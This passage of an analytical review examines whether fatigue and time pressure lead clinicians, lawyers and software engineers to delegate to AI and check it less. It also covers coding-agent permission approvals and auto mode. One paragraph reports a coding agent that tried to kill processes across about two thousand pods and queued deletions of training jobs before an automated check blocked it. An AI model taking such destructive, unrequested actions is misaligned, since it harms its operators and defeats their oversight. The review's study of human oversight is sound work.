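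Emergency departments put more pressure on their staff, and two studies there examined ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. Doctors could choose case by case whether to use them. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) followed 100 doctors at Stanford, who used the scribe in 18.2% of 10,344 encounters. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 departments of the Inova health system, where clinicians used one for 8.6% of notes. The published counts can be used to calculate the share of encounters in which clinicians used the scribe at each level of urgency.

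| Urgency of the case | Stanford | Inova |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most urgent) | 0 of 8 cases | 9.0% |
| 2 | 11.4% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 18.6% | 17.4% |
| 4 | 19.6% | 15.6% |
| 5 (least urgent) | 19.2% | 14.0% |

The Inova paper reports more encounters with AI than notes with AI, which makes little sense if each of those encounters produced an AI note, so comparing the rows is more useful than relying on the exact percentages.

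Clinicians used the scribe least for the most urgent cases, which presumably demanded the most of them. This resembles how the drivers took back control in heavy traffic, and it's the opposite of what you would expect if demanding work always pushed people toward AI. But clinicians also have practical reasons not to record an emergency, since several people may be talking at once and the patient may be unable to speak. Stanford doctors used the scribe in 40% of telemedicine encounters but only 10% of those in the triage area and lobby, where they assess people quickly. Hurried doctors may not have wanted to set up a recording, or a lobby may just be a bad place to make one.

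None of these studies reports how tired or rushed clinicians were just before they chose whether to use AI. A patient's urgency is a poor substitute, because a doctor can be exhausted while treating a sprained ankle. The Stanford researchers used doctors' shift schedules to separate paperwork done during a shift from paperwork done afterwards. They could use the same schedules to check whether doctors use the scribe more in the last hour of a shift than in the first. A one-question sleepiness rating at login would be even better, because some doctors start their shifts tired.

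### Ten seconds per image

The best experiment on clinicians under time pressure comes from pathology. Pathologists often estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumor cells, because some genetic tests are unreliable when the sample has too few of them. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 experts, 25 of them pathologists, to make this estimate for 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with an AI's figure on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real model that did very well on about half of the images and made large errors on some of the others.

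The table shows how far the experts' estimates were from the truth on average, in percentage points.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| With AI | 11.74 | 12.23 |

Experts were more accurate with AI, and even when hurried they did slightly better with it than unhurried experts did alone. The improvement with AI was statistically significant, while the overall effect of time pressure was not. But everyone did the unaided round first, so practice may explain part of the improvement despite the two-week gap.

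The researchers measured harm using a threshold of 25% tumor cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side of the threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing wrong advice. In 29 others, an expert moved from the wrong side to the correct one after seeing good advice.

Time pressure didn't make the harmful reversals more common. Nineteen occurred with the countdown and 19 without it, though with counts this small, the true rates could differ by about four percentage points either way. The errors made under the countdown were larger, averaging 27.8 points from the truth compared with 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. That is plausible, but the errors varied so much that chance alone would produce a gap this large nearly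 one time in five, even if the 38 cases are treated as independent.

The 7% is a share of all estimates made with AI, including those where the advice was good or the expert had been wrong from the start, so it also isn't the rate at which experts missed the AI's errors. If the AI had put a quarter of the images on the wrong side of the line, experts would have seen such advice 140 times, and the 38 reversals would be at least 27% of the cases where one could have happened. Some experts might have crossed the line on a second look without any AI, though, because these estimates vary a lot. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often that happens.

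Hurried experts did rely more on the AI across all the images. The researchers calculated reliance as

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

where "first" is the expert's unaided estimate. An expert who first said 30%, then saw the AI's 50% and settled on 40%, would score 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. The average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. But the formula counts any change of mind as reliance. An expert who moved away from the AI, from 30% to 20%, would still score 0.25. If people's guesses vary more when they are hurried, the score would rise even if they paid the AI no extra attention.

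### Three papers from one experiment

The team published two more papers on the subject, but all three almost certainly rest on one experiment with 28 people and so do not support each other independently. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) state in *Stuck on Suggestions* that they extend the analysis of the same data. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, which appeared at a conference in 2025, describe the same task, countdown and mix of 28 experts, and report an identical test result for reliance under time pressure.

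The 2026 paper examines anchoring, the tendency of a number you have just seen to pull your own estimate toward it. The researchers modeled each final estimate as a mix of the expert's first estimate and the AI's figure. With the countdown, the first estimate had a weight of 0.50, down from 0.57 without it, and the AI's figure had a weight of 0.48, up from 0.41. Unlike the reliance score, this method accounts for the direction of a change, so its results are better evidence that hurried experts moved toward the AI. Experts with more years of experience relied on the AI less.

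The conference paper is about false confirmation, in which the AI makes the same kind of error as the person and so seems to confirm her answer. The AI's wrong figure had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer when it was within 15 points of an expert's own wrong estimate and wrong in the same direction, compared with 0.43 when the two were further apart. Experts were also more confident when the AI agreed with them, rating their confidence at 3.87 out of 5 instead of 3.24.

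The researchers expected time pressure to make false confirmation worse, but they found a weaker link. For each extra point between the AI's figure and an expert's first estimate, the final answer ended up 0.65 points further from the AI's figure without the countdown and 0.56 points further with it. This is nearly the same finding as the heavier weight that hurried experts gave the AI. If an expert averages the two figures and gives the AI's a weight of w, the final answer differs from the AI's figure by 1 − w times the original gap, so a smaller slope means a larger w. The weaker link doesn't show that hurried experts were better at noticing when the AI shared their mistake.

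The pathologists may have given the AI more weight because hurried people stick with whatever came first. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in emergency medicine, describes earlier experiments consistent with this. People under time pressure were less likely to depart from the AI's recommendation when they saw it at the start of a task, and less likely to change their minds when they saw it after deciding. The pathologists saw the AI's figure along with the image, two weeks after making their own estimate.

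The experiment doesn't show whether rushed clinicians open an AI tool more often, because the 28 experts did not choose whether to consult the AI. A countdown is also an unusual kind of pressure. The researchers point out that pathologists normally feel rushed by the backlog of samples, and can decide which ones to hurry.

### Drafts that look finished

Doctors can face that sort of backlog in their inboxes, where AI now drafts replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 professionals at a New York health system for about ten months. Patients sent more than 55,000 messages in that time, according to NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. The professionals used the drafts only 19.4% of the time. Better prompts raised use from 12% to 20%, which suggests that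 the quality of the drafts strongly affected whether professionals used them.

AI drafts may not save busy clinicians much time. In New York the AI drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so staff had more to read. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies in which doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading, took as long to reply as they had before, and sent longer answers. More recently, Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reported on an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, in which drafts often missed the clinical context. These averages don't show whether doctors use more drafts on days when their inboxes are full.

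In the live trials covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, nearly all drafts needed editing before doctors sent them. This is somewhat reassuring, but a doctor can make a message's tone warmer and still miss a wrong dose. To measure how often doctors catch errors, researchers need to know which drafts contained errors and check whether those errors reached the patient.

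*For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. The students in the air traffic simulation had a similar problem when the automation missed a conflict and sounded no alarm.

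Busy clinicians may not check AI drafts as thoroughly as clinicians in simulations do. In the simulations in the review, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. Stanford doctors using the scribe averaged 2.9 minutes per patient on all their documentation during the shift. The notes and software were different, so this doesn't prove that the Stanford doctors checked less, but the simulations may overstate the share of errors that clinicians would catch in an emergency department. At Inova, clinicians spent about as long editing AI notes as conventional ones, but nobody counted the errors they found.

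Radiologists read chest X-rays faster when they can see that AI found nothing abnormal. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* covers 11 radiologists who read 18,680 chest X-rays in their normal work, with AI results visible for two months and hidden for two. When the AI found nothing abnormal, they took 10.8 seconds per image if they could see its result and 13.1 seconds if they couldn't. When the AI found an abnormality, seeing the result made no difference to their speed.

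That may be sensible, but it left them less time to catch anything the AI had missed. Reading times alone don't show how many problems they overlooked. A radiologist working alone at night might speed up even more, but evidence on how radiologists use AI overnight is hard to find. AI may also make up for some of a doctor's decline in performance late in a shift, as *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* suggests for colonoscopy.

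### Why busy clinicians ignore alerts

Hospital software also interrupts doctors with warnings about drug interactions and reminders about overdue tests, and busy clinicians seem to rely on these alerts less. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York who received almost 1.3 million reminders in three and a half years. Clinicians who got more than the typical 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8% of them, compared with 26.7% for the rest. After adjusting for other differences, each additional reminder per visit went with a 30% lower chance of accepting each one. Repeated reminders for the same patient also lowered acceptance. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings, regardless of how many they received.

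The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference to how often they accepted reminders. This is weaker evidence against an effect of workload than it seems, because yearly totals may mostly separate full-time from part-time staff, and a clinician with few visits a year can still have very busy days. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians' averages, so they couldn't tell whether individual clinicians dismissed more reminders on their busiest days. They also found no steady decline in acceptance after a new reminder came into use. That counts against the idea that clinicians stop noticing familiar messages, and fits better with their having too many messages to deal with at once.

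Ignoring an alert is often the right decision, because many are irrelevant and some arrive at a bad moment. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* explained why alerts that appear when someone opens a patient's chart are easy to dismiss: "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal". But oversight requires reading an alert before dismissing it, even if the alert turns out to be wrong.

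Busy clinicians may choose whichever response is quickest, which would make them rely less on alerts and more on AI drafts. An alert appears while a doctor is doing something else, and accepting it usually creates work, such as ordering a test and explaining it to the patient. She can dismiss it with one click. Approving a draft note or reply is also quick, but if she rejects it, she has to write it herself.

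Interruption alone doesn't seem to determine whether people accept an AI's suggestion. Coding agents also interrupt people to ask for permission to run a command, yet most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous one. Approving it let them continue their work. This explanation fits the pathologists less well, because typing the AI's number was no quicker than typing a different one, though it did save them the effort of looking closely at the cells.

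The explanation also predicts that clinicians will use drafts less when the drafts need heavy editing, which may be why clinicians in New York used so few. Researchers could test the explanation in a simulation by giving doctors the same recommendations either as pop-up reminders or as orders already filled in and waiting for a signature. They would make some of the recommendations wrong and vary how many patients were waiting. If the explanation is right, doctors with a full waiting room would dismiss more of the reminders and sign more of the orders, including the wrong ones.

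## What do offices, law firms and software teams show?

Office software records when people hand a task to AI, but rarely how they had slept or what was due that day. The simplest way to fill that gap is to ask the same people every day about their sleep, their deadlines and what they gave to AI.

### What daily diaries record

Researchers have run several diary studies of AI at work, but most look for the effects of AI use rather than its causes. *Examining the Impact of Daily AI-Supported Work on Employee Outcomes* followed 173 US employees for ten days. On days when they felt that AI supported more of their work, they were more likely to see it as a challenge, which was associated with reshaping their tasks and trying new ideas. They also saw it as a hindrance and worried about AI replacing them. *Using Augmentation-Based AI Tool at Work*, another daily study, looked at how frequent use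 helps or hinders learning. Neither tested whether a bad night's sleep or a deadline came before days of heavy use.

*If the Machine Is As Good As Me* (2024) studied how productive and accomplished 21 young professionals on a full-time course felt. They reported their ChatGPT use at six every evening for two weeks. An evening survey would be a poor way to test whether tiredness leads people to use AI, because the day's AI use may already have affected how tired they are.

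*Dear Diary* (2024), a three-week workplace trial of AI coding tools, comes closer to what is needed. Every day, participants rated their energy from 1 to 5 and said whether they had used such tools. The trial decided who got the tools, but those people chose when to use them, so researchers could compare each person's use on low-energy days with her use on other days. People in the control group said how they might have used the tools that day if they had been allowed to. The tools can't have caused that group's tiredness, so if its members wanted AI more on low-energy days, that would suggest that people turn to AI when they are tired, though wanting a tool takes less effort than using one.

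In *Artificial Intelligence Use and Cognitive Resource Allocation*, people who rarely used AI for academic tasks reported the most time pressure, with an average score of 75, compared with 36 for daily users and 33 for occasional users. This seems to contradict the idea that pressure pushes people toward AI, but the paper suggests that AI may have relieved the pressure on those who used it. Since everyone gave their ratings only once, the study can't show how much pressure the daily users would have felt without AI.

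### Chat logs by the hour

AI companies know when people send each request. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot by topic and hour. On desktop computers, work and careers were the most common topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., and technology was the most common the rest of the time. Religion and philosophy rose in the ranking at night. On phones, health was the most common topic at every hour.

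The data don't appear to show exhausted people handing over their work at midnight, but this could easily be happening without showing up in them. The researchers left out business accounts, where much of that work would be. They also ranked topics against each other at each hour without reporting the number of conversations, so a topic can rise at night just because people ask less about others. If philosophy made up 10 of 1,000 conversations at 3 p.m. and 3 of 100 at 3 a.m., its share would have tripled while fewer people asked about it.

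Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) tracks the use of its model Claude in the same way. Requests for help with business correspondence peak slightly between 10 and 11 a.m. On nights and weekends, the work people bring to Claude shifts toward better-paid occupations, such as marketing management and programming. Anthropic suggests that people in these jobs are more likely to work outside normal hours. Logs of late-night and daytime work therefore cover different people, so they could differ even if nobody changed their habits when tired.

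Like other usage logs, these don't record how much work people did without AI. Suppose a firm's staff send 200 requests an hour in the afternoon and 40 an hour at 11 p.m. If 100 people are working in the afternoon and 10 at night, requests per person have doubled, although the total has fallen by 80%. Even that wouldn't show that people use AI more when they work late, since the ten who stay may be the firm's heaviest AI users at any hour.

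Requests for sleep advice do reveal something about the person's state, and people make them to Claude most often around 5 a.m. With suitable privacy protection, a company could check whether those people hand over more work to AI that day than they usually do.

AI use follows deadlines more clearly. On April 14, the day before the US tax filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common a topic in conversations with Claude as on an average day in May. They stayed about as common on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th. This doesn't show that deadlines make people delegate more, because many people do their taxes in the last few days, with or without help. If eight times as many people were working on their taxes on April 14, the share of them who turned to Claude would not have changed. Comparing the requests with the number of returns filed each day would better show whether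 people delegate more near the deadline.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers' mistakes with AI are unusually well documented because judges write about them in their rulings. A chatbot invents a court decision, a lawyer cites it without checking, and the other side can't find it. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such rulings, which listed more than 500 by November 2025. It records who relied on the AI, but not how tired or rushed they were. Many were people representing themselves, who have no colleague to check their work.

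In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury from a serving cart. Judge P. Kevin Castel's order describes how the lawyer Steven Schwartz researched a brief with ChatGPT and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it without reading the cases. Schwartz explained that his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, and that he had not realized ChatGPT could invent cases. Neither reason involves fatigue, and haste can't explain what followed. The airline's lawyers wrote in March that they could not find several of the cases. LoDuca asked the court for more time to produce copies, saying he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. In late April LoDuca filed supposed copies, which also came from ChatGPT. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

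In *People v. Crabill* (2023), Colorado's disciplinary judge suspended the lawyer Zachariah Crabill for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve and the rest on probation. Crabill had filed a kind of motion he had never drafted before, citing cases from ChatGPT that he had not read. He discovered before the hearing that some were wrong or didn't exist, but he kept quiet, and when the judge hearing the motion raised concerns, he blamed a legal intern. Six days later he admitted using ChatGPT. His inexperience fits the idea that people hand over tasks they doubt they can do themselves.

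Both orders show why a lawyer's excuse to a judge is weak evidence of what caused the mistake. LoDuca and Crabill each gave the court a false account while trying to stay out of trouble. Lawyers who plead illness, a deadline or a heavy caseload may well be telling the truth, but they also have a reason to say so rather than admit that they never check. Even a true excuse may not identify the cause. If lawyers write 80% of all briefs against a deadline, about 80% of those who file invented cases could honestly say they were rushed, even if rushing made no difference. To tell whether it did, we would need to know how often equally rushed lawyers check their citations, but those who check seldom have to explain themselves to a judge.

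### How people supervise coding agents

Software teams leave more detailed records because a coding agent can ask for permission before each step. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. When it presents a plan before starting work, however, they reject it 39% of the time, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement. They may read plans more closely because there are few of them, whereas permission requests can arrive hundreds of times a day. They may also reject plans for reasons of taste, so neither rate measures how often users catch mistakes.

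Many users have stopped approving each step. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers practically equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all approvals switched off.

These settings stay on after the strain has passed, which makes its effect harder to see. Suppose our engineer clicks "don't ask again" at eleven one night because she is too tired to read another request. The next morning she is rested, but the agent still doesn't ask. Her log would then show the same lack of approvals at all hours, and an analyst would find no link with tiredness. The covariance in the earlier formula would be zero because her oversight would be as weak at every hour as it was at the worst one.

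People who are asked too often to approve an AI agent's actions may switch the approvals off and so supervise it less. Anthropic reports that engineers at Gusto, a payroll company, were moving toward bypassing the checks entirely because of "permission fatigue". Gusto responded by adopting auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. This is a vendor's description of a customer, and the engineers may have been more annoyed than tired.

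Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions in August 2026, starting with its individual and team plans. Sessions without human approval are now weaker evidence of what users want, because many users never chose the setting.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves then, and they may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. If so, the gap would exaggerate how badly people check.

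### Experience or fatigue?

New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's February study. The figure is above 40% for people with at least 750 sessions, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as growing trust, but adds that Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, so some may be changing the setting to suit their preferences.

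Fatigue is a poor explanation for a rise spread over hundreds of sessions, because most people recover at least partly overnight. If ordinary tiredness mattered, people would approve more automatically in the tenth hour of work than in the first, then return to their usual habits the next day. Experience would instead increase automatic approval even in the first hour, week after week. The study's published comparison groups users only by experience, so it can't separate the two effects. People who reach 750 sessions must also like the tool, and may have trusted it more than others did from the start.

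The same study found that interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. That could mean weaker oversight, but better models also need less correcting.

Agents also take more actions per instruction when the user is more expert. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical instruction from a novice set off about five actions, and one from an expert set off about 12, a gap of 140%. Much of that gap comes from differences in the work. After adjusting for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the model and the month, Anthropic found 9% more actions for each step up a five-point scale of expertise, which compounds to about 41% from bottom to top.

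Experts may hand over longer stretches of work because they can say exactly what they want, which is much more reassuring than if they were too tired to do the work themselves. A log of the agent's actions would look the same in both cases. The measure of expertise could also hide fatigue, because Claude rated users partly on how precise their instructions were. An expert who wrote vaguely at the end of a long day might have been rated as less expert.

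### Several agents, and agents that work overnight

Even a well-rested person can become overloaded by running several agents at once. The median turn in Claude Code, the agent's work between one instruction and the next, lasts about 45 seconds, according to the jc-aiwiki notes. If someone ran four agents at that pace and replied to each immediately, one would finish about every 11 seconds. Anthropic's expertise study doesn't show how common this is. It found that 5% of sessions were mainly for testing code or coordinating agents and automated pipelines, but that category wouldn't include four ordinary sessions open side by side.

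Some agents work while nobody is watching. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode to run research agents overnight, and they return finished code for review by morning. The expertise study excludes this kind of non-interactive use, which Anthropic says makes up a substantial share of activity.

An overnight run is the extreme case of delegation without oversight, because the engineer catches no errors while she sleeps, however alert she was when she went to bed. Her alertness still matters in the evening, when she decides what the agent may access and change, and in the morning, when she reads what it produced. The overnight run may even help her catch errors that sit in the code until someone reviews it. If the agent had finished at ten at night, she would have skimmed its four hundred lines, but by nine the next day she may read them properly. If six agents have each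 left her that much, though, she will start the day overloaded.

Reviewing an agent's overnight work in the morning is too late to stop errors that take effect immediately. In a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes in bulk across about two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software. It also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. The automated check caught the commands before they ran. If the company had relied on an engineer to approve each step, the agent would have had to wait while she slept, so a team that wants work done overnight has a strong reason to remove the human check.

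### Tired from supervising

Overseeing AI all day may strain the people who do it. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) announces a survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies, which Julie Bedard and colleagues described in *Harvard Business Review*. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced this kind of mental fatigue. People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. Allwork.Space's *Heavy AI Use Is Causing “Brain Fry” Among Workers, Study Finds* (2026) reports that constant monitoring was the biggest source of strain, and that affected workers had 33% more decision fatigue.

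The survey is weak evidence that using AI causes mental fatigue. The researchers define brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's capacity, so anyone who reports it is already blaming AI. They also asked whether people had ever felt this way, so the 14% figure is a poor guide to how many feel it at any given time. Bedard told Axios that her team had noticed the problem in people seen as high performers. Such people may have had too much to do before they started using several agents, and may have started for that reason.

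The results by occupation also need caution, because some of the groups must be small. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* gives rates of 26% in marketing, 18% in software development and about 9% among managers. Even if everyone in the survey used AI, 14% would be only about 208 people.

In *From Gains to Strains* (2025), some software developers said they spent more time cleaning up after AI tools, and others said their employers forced them to use AI so that managers could report a number. Developers who faced heavier demands at work also reported more burnout, with a standardized coefficient of 0.40. Freedom to decide when to use AI seemed to protect them, but it also lets people wait to delegate until they are tired. Employers can reduce this selection effect by imposing a quota for AI use, but that may leave everyone more exhausted.

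### Recruiters with a better AI

People may also check less because the AI is good. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge which of 44 job applicants were good enough at math to interview. The applicants' details came from an international skills survey, so he knew their real scores. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one of three AIs, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. After 12 practice cases, the recruiters judged 32 more without feedback. The table gives his estimates for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

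| AI's accuracy | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Seconds per applicant | Clicks per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each applicant than those with the 85% AI, and the evidence for this difference is strong. But the difference in correct decisions between the two groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker AI did better on a score that also took account of their confidence, but only at the edge of significance. The groups hardly differed in how often they clicked to open parts of an application. Recruiters with the 85% AI also took about as long as those with no AI, so it would be more accurate to say that the weaker AI made recruiters work harder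 than to say that the better one made them less attentive. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which is too strong.

Dell'Acqua doesn't report what share of the AI's errors recruiters caught, but his averages are enough to calculate it. Recruiters overrode the 85%-accurate AI in about 26% of cases and ended up 10.6 points less accurate than the AI alone. So they must have overturned correct advice in about 18% of cases and wrong advice in about 8%. Since the AI was wrong in 15% of cases, they caught roughly half of its errors. By the same calculation, recruiters using the 75%-accurate AI caught about 95% of its errors, but they also overturned nearly a third of its correct advice.

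Inattention may explain only part of this large gap in oversight, because the better AI's remaining mistakes were probably on harder applicants, whom even an attentive recruiter would have misjudged. Collins (2024) notes in *Human-AI collaboration* that the instructions described the better AI in warmer words as well as with a higher number, so nobody can tell which made people trust it. He adds that the firm would have done best by using the 85% AI without any recruiters.

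### How use could feed selection

Neither the survey nor the recruiter experiment shows that tired people choose to delegate. The survey didn't record such choices, and Dell'Acqua decided who got which AI. But his model suggests how strain and a better AI could combine to lead people to delegate. A recruiter in the model can follow the AI, or she can study the applicant herself, which takes effort C and always gives the right answer. A correct decision is worth 1, so studying has a net value of 1 − C, and following the AI has an expected value equal to the probability that it is right.

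Suppose C is 0.1 when she is alert. Studying is worth 0.9, which beats following an AI that is right 75% or 85% of the time, so she checks both. If tiredness raises C to 0.2, studying is worth 0.8, so she still checks the 75% AI but follows the 85% one blindly. As AI improves, less tiredness may be enough to make people follow it without checking. This example assumes that studying always gives the right answer, but these recruiters got only 72% right on their own. With a lower accuracy, the example would have them give up checking sooner.

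Fatigue from supervising could feed selection more directly. If a morning of watching agents wears the engineer out, she may hand over more in the afternoon, which gives her more to watch. To see how far this might go, take the invented figures from before, in which she delegates 20% of tasks when alert and 80% when strained. She was strained for 20% of her tasks, so she delegated 32% overall. Now suppose that the 20% is what she would have with no agents to supervise, and that every 10 points of delegation add 2 points of strain. Writing T for the share of tasks that come up under strain and D for the share she delegates,

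D = 0.2 + 0.6T

T = 0.2 + 0.2D

Solving these gives a D of about 36% and a T of about 27%. Her average catch rate on delegated tasks falls from 0.65 to 0.60. The loop settles because each round adds only 12% as much as the one before (0.6 × 0.2).

Delegation could equally reduce her strain. People in Yu and colleagues' experiments found tasks less effortful with AI, at least when the tasks were short. If every 10 points of delegation removed 2 points of strain, her catch rate would rise to 0.70 by the same arithmetic. An employer could test which happens by randomly assigning engineers to supervise agents or write code themselves in the morning, then letting everyone delegate freely in the afternoon.

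## When is handing over in a strained state still the safer choice?

Someone who checks an AI's work badly may still do better to delegate if she would do the work even worse herself. At ten at night, the engineer with the billing program can have an agent write the change and then skim it, or she can write it while exhausted. As before, e is the agent's error rate and c is her catch rate. Let h be the share of such tasks in which she would leave an error if she did them herself in her present state. Delegation leaves fewer errors when

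e × (1 − c) < h

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer in a strained state catches 40% of an agent's errors and would leave an error in 8% of the tasks if she did them herself. If the agent errs on 5% of tasks, 3% still contain errors after her review, so she should delegate. If it errs on 20%, 12% still contain errors, so she should write the change herself. The break-even error rate for the agent is h / (1 − c), or about 13%, where h is her own error rate and c is the share of the agent's errors she catches. If the agent errs on fewer than 8% of tasks, delegating is better even if she checks nothing.

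Strain can move the break-even point either way, because it affects both her work and her checking. Suppose that after a night's sleep she leaves errors in 2% of tasks and catches 90% of the agent's. Her break-even rate is then 20%, so an agent that errs on 15% of tasks is worth using in the morning but not at night. Here, strain quadrupled her own errors and made her miss six times as many of the agent's. If her checking had worsened less than her writing, tiredness would have strengthened the case for delegating. This can happen, as the Berlin students showed when they checked their aid more carefully after a night awake.

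### Worse errors, and waiting until morning

Counting errors is enough only if they all do the same harm. An exhausted engineer might mislabel a column, while an agent with broad permissions might delete the table. If the agent's uncaught errors do three times as much harm as hers on average, the break-even rate drops from 13% to about 4.4%, and she should no longer delegate to the agent that errs on 5% of tasks.

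She could also go to bed. The table compares her options using the same invented figures, in tasks with an error left per hundred.

| Choice | Agent errs on 5% | Agent errs on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Write it herself tonight | 8 | 8 |
| Delegate and check tonight | 3 | 12 |
| Write it herself tomorrow | 2 | 2 |
| Delegate tonight and check tomorrow | 0.5 | 2 |

Waiting is the best option in both columns, provided that the delay does little harm and the agent's work can't take effect overnight. A billing change can often wait until morning. An air traffic controller with two converging aircraft has to act now, so only the first two rows are real options for her.

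### Machines that step in at overload

Some designers use adaptive automation, in which a system takes on more of the work when it detects that the person is overloaded and gives it back when the load falls. They deliberately concentrate delegation at the times when the person has the least attention to spare, which lowers the average oversight of delegated tasks. They accept that because an overloaded person would also do the work badly.

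In a 2007 experiment by Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell, people operated simulated uncrewed aircraft while a neural network estimated their workload from physiological signals. They performed better when the simulator helped them at moments of high workload than when it helped at random times or not at all, which suggests that the timing mattered. The benefit was greatest when the researchers set the workload threshold for helping separately for each person.

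That is good evidence for helping people when they are overloaded, but the system chose when to help. A person who feels overwhelmed may hand over the wrong task or hand it over too late. The experiment also measured how well people performed with help, which doesn't show how they would cope if the help were wrong. When their workload was high, students in the air traffic simulation were less likely to resolve conflicts that the automation had missed. An adaptive system therefore has to be reliable enough to pass the break-even test with a low catch rate.

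### Colonoscopies late in the day

Studies of colonoscopy test more directly whether AI can make up for a decline late in a shift. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. A doctor's detection rate is the share of patients in whom they find at least one. In earlier research, each extra percentage point in the detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer appearing between screenings.

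*Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* combined two randomized trials in Wuhan covering 1,780 colonoscopies. One AI system marked possible polyps on the screen. Another monitored how the doctor withdrew the camera, because doctors who rush this step leave parts of the bowel unseen. The researchers compared the last two hours of each morning and afternoon session with the earlier hours.

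| Detection rate | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| AI marks polyps | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| AI monitors withdrawal | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| Both systems | 27.8% | 35.4% |
| All AI groups together | 23.0% | 22.1% |

AI raised the odds of finding an adenoma by a factor of 1.6 early and 3.8 late. If the two estimates are independent, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. This is the strongest evidence here that AI can help people most when they are performing worst.

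However, the polyp-marking system may not have done much to remove the decline. With that system alone, detection still fell by about 11 percentage points, although the fall could be chance (p = 0.08). Detection held up in the groups where AI monitored the withdrawal of the scope. The monitoring system checks the doctor's work instead of doing it for her, so the trials partly tested the reverse of delegation, with a machine overseeing a tired person.

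The trials randomly assigned patients to AI or no AI, but not to a time of day. Late patients were more likely than early ones to have come for a diagnosis (37% compared with 27%). The researchers adjusted for this and several other differences, but the late results without AI still rest on only 15 patients with adenomas out of 263. They also didn't measure how tired anyone was.

A newer analysis from Montreal, *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026), found nearly the opposite. It compared 880 colonoscopies that used polyp-marking AI with 820 that didn't. Without AI, doctors found adenomas in 39.4% of their first three patients of the day and 40.9% of later ones. With AI, the rate fell from 49.9% in the first three patients to 39.9% in later ones. The researchers suggest that doctors stop responding to the prompts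 after seeing too many of them.

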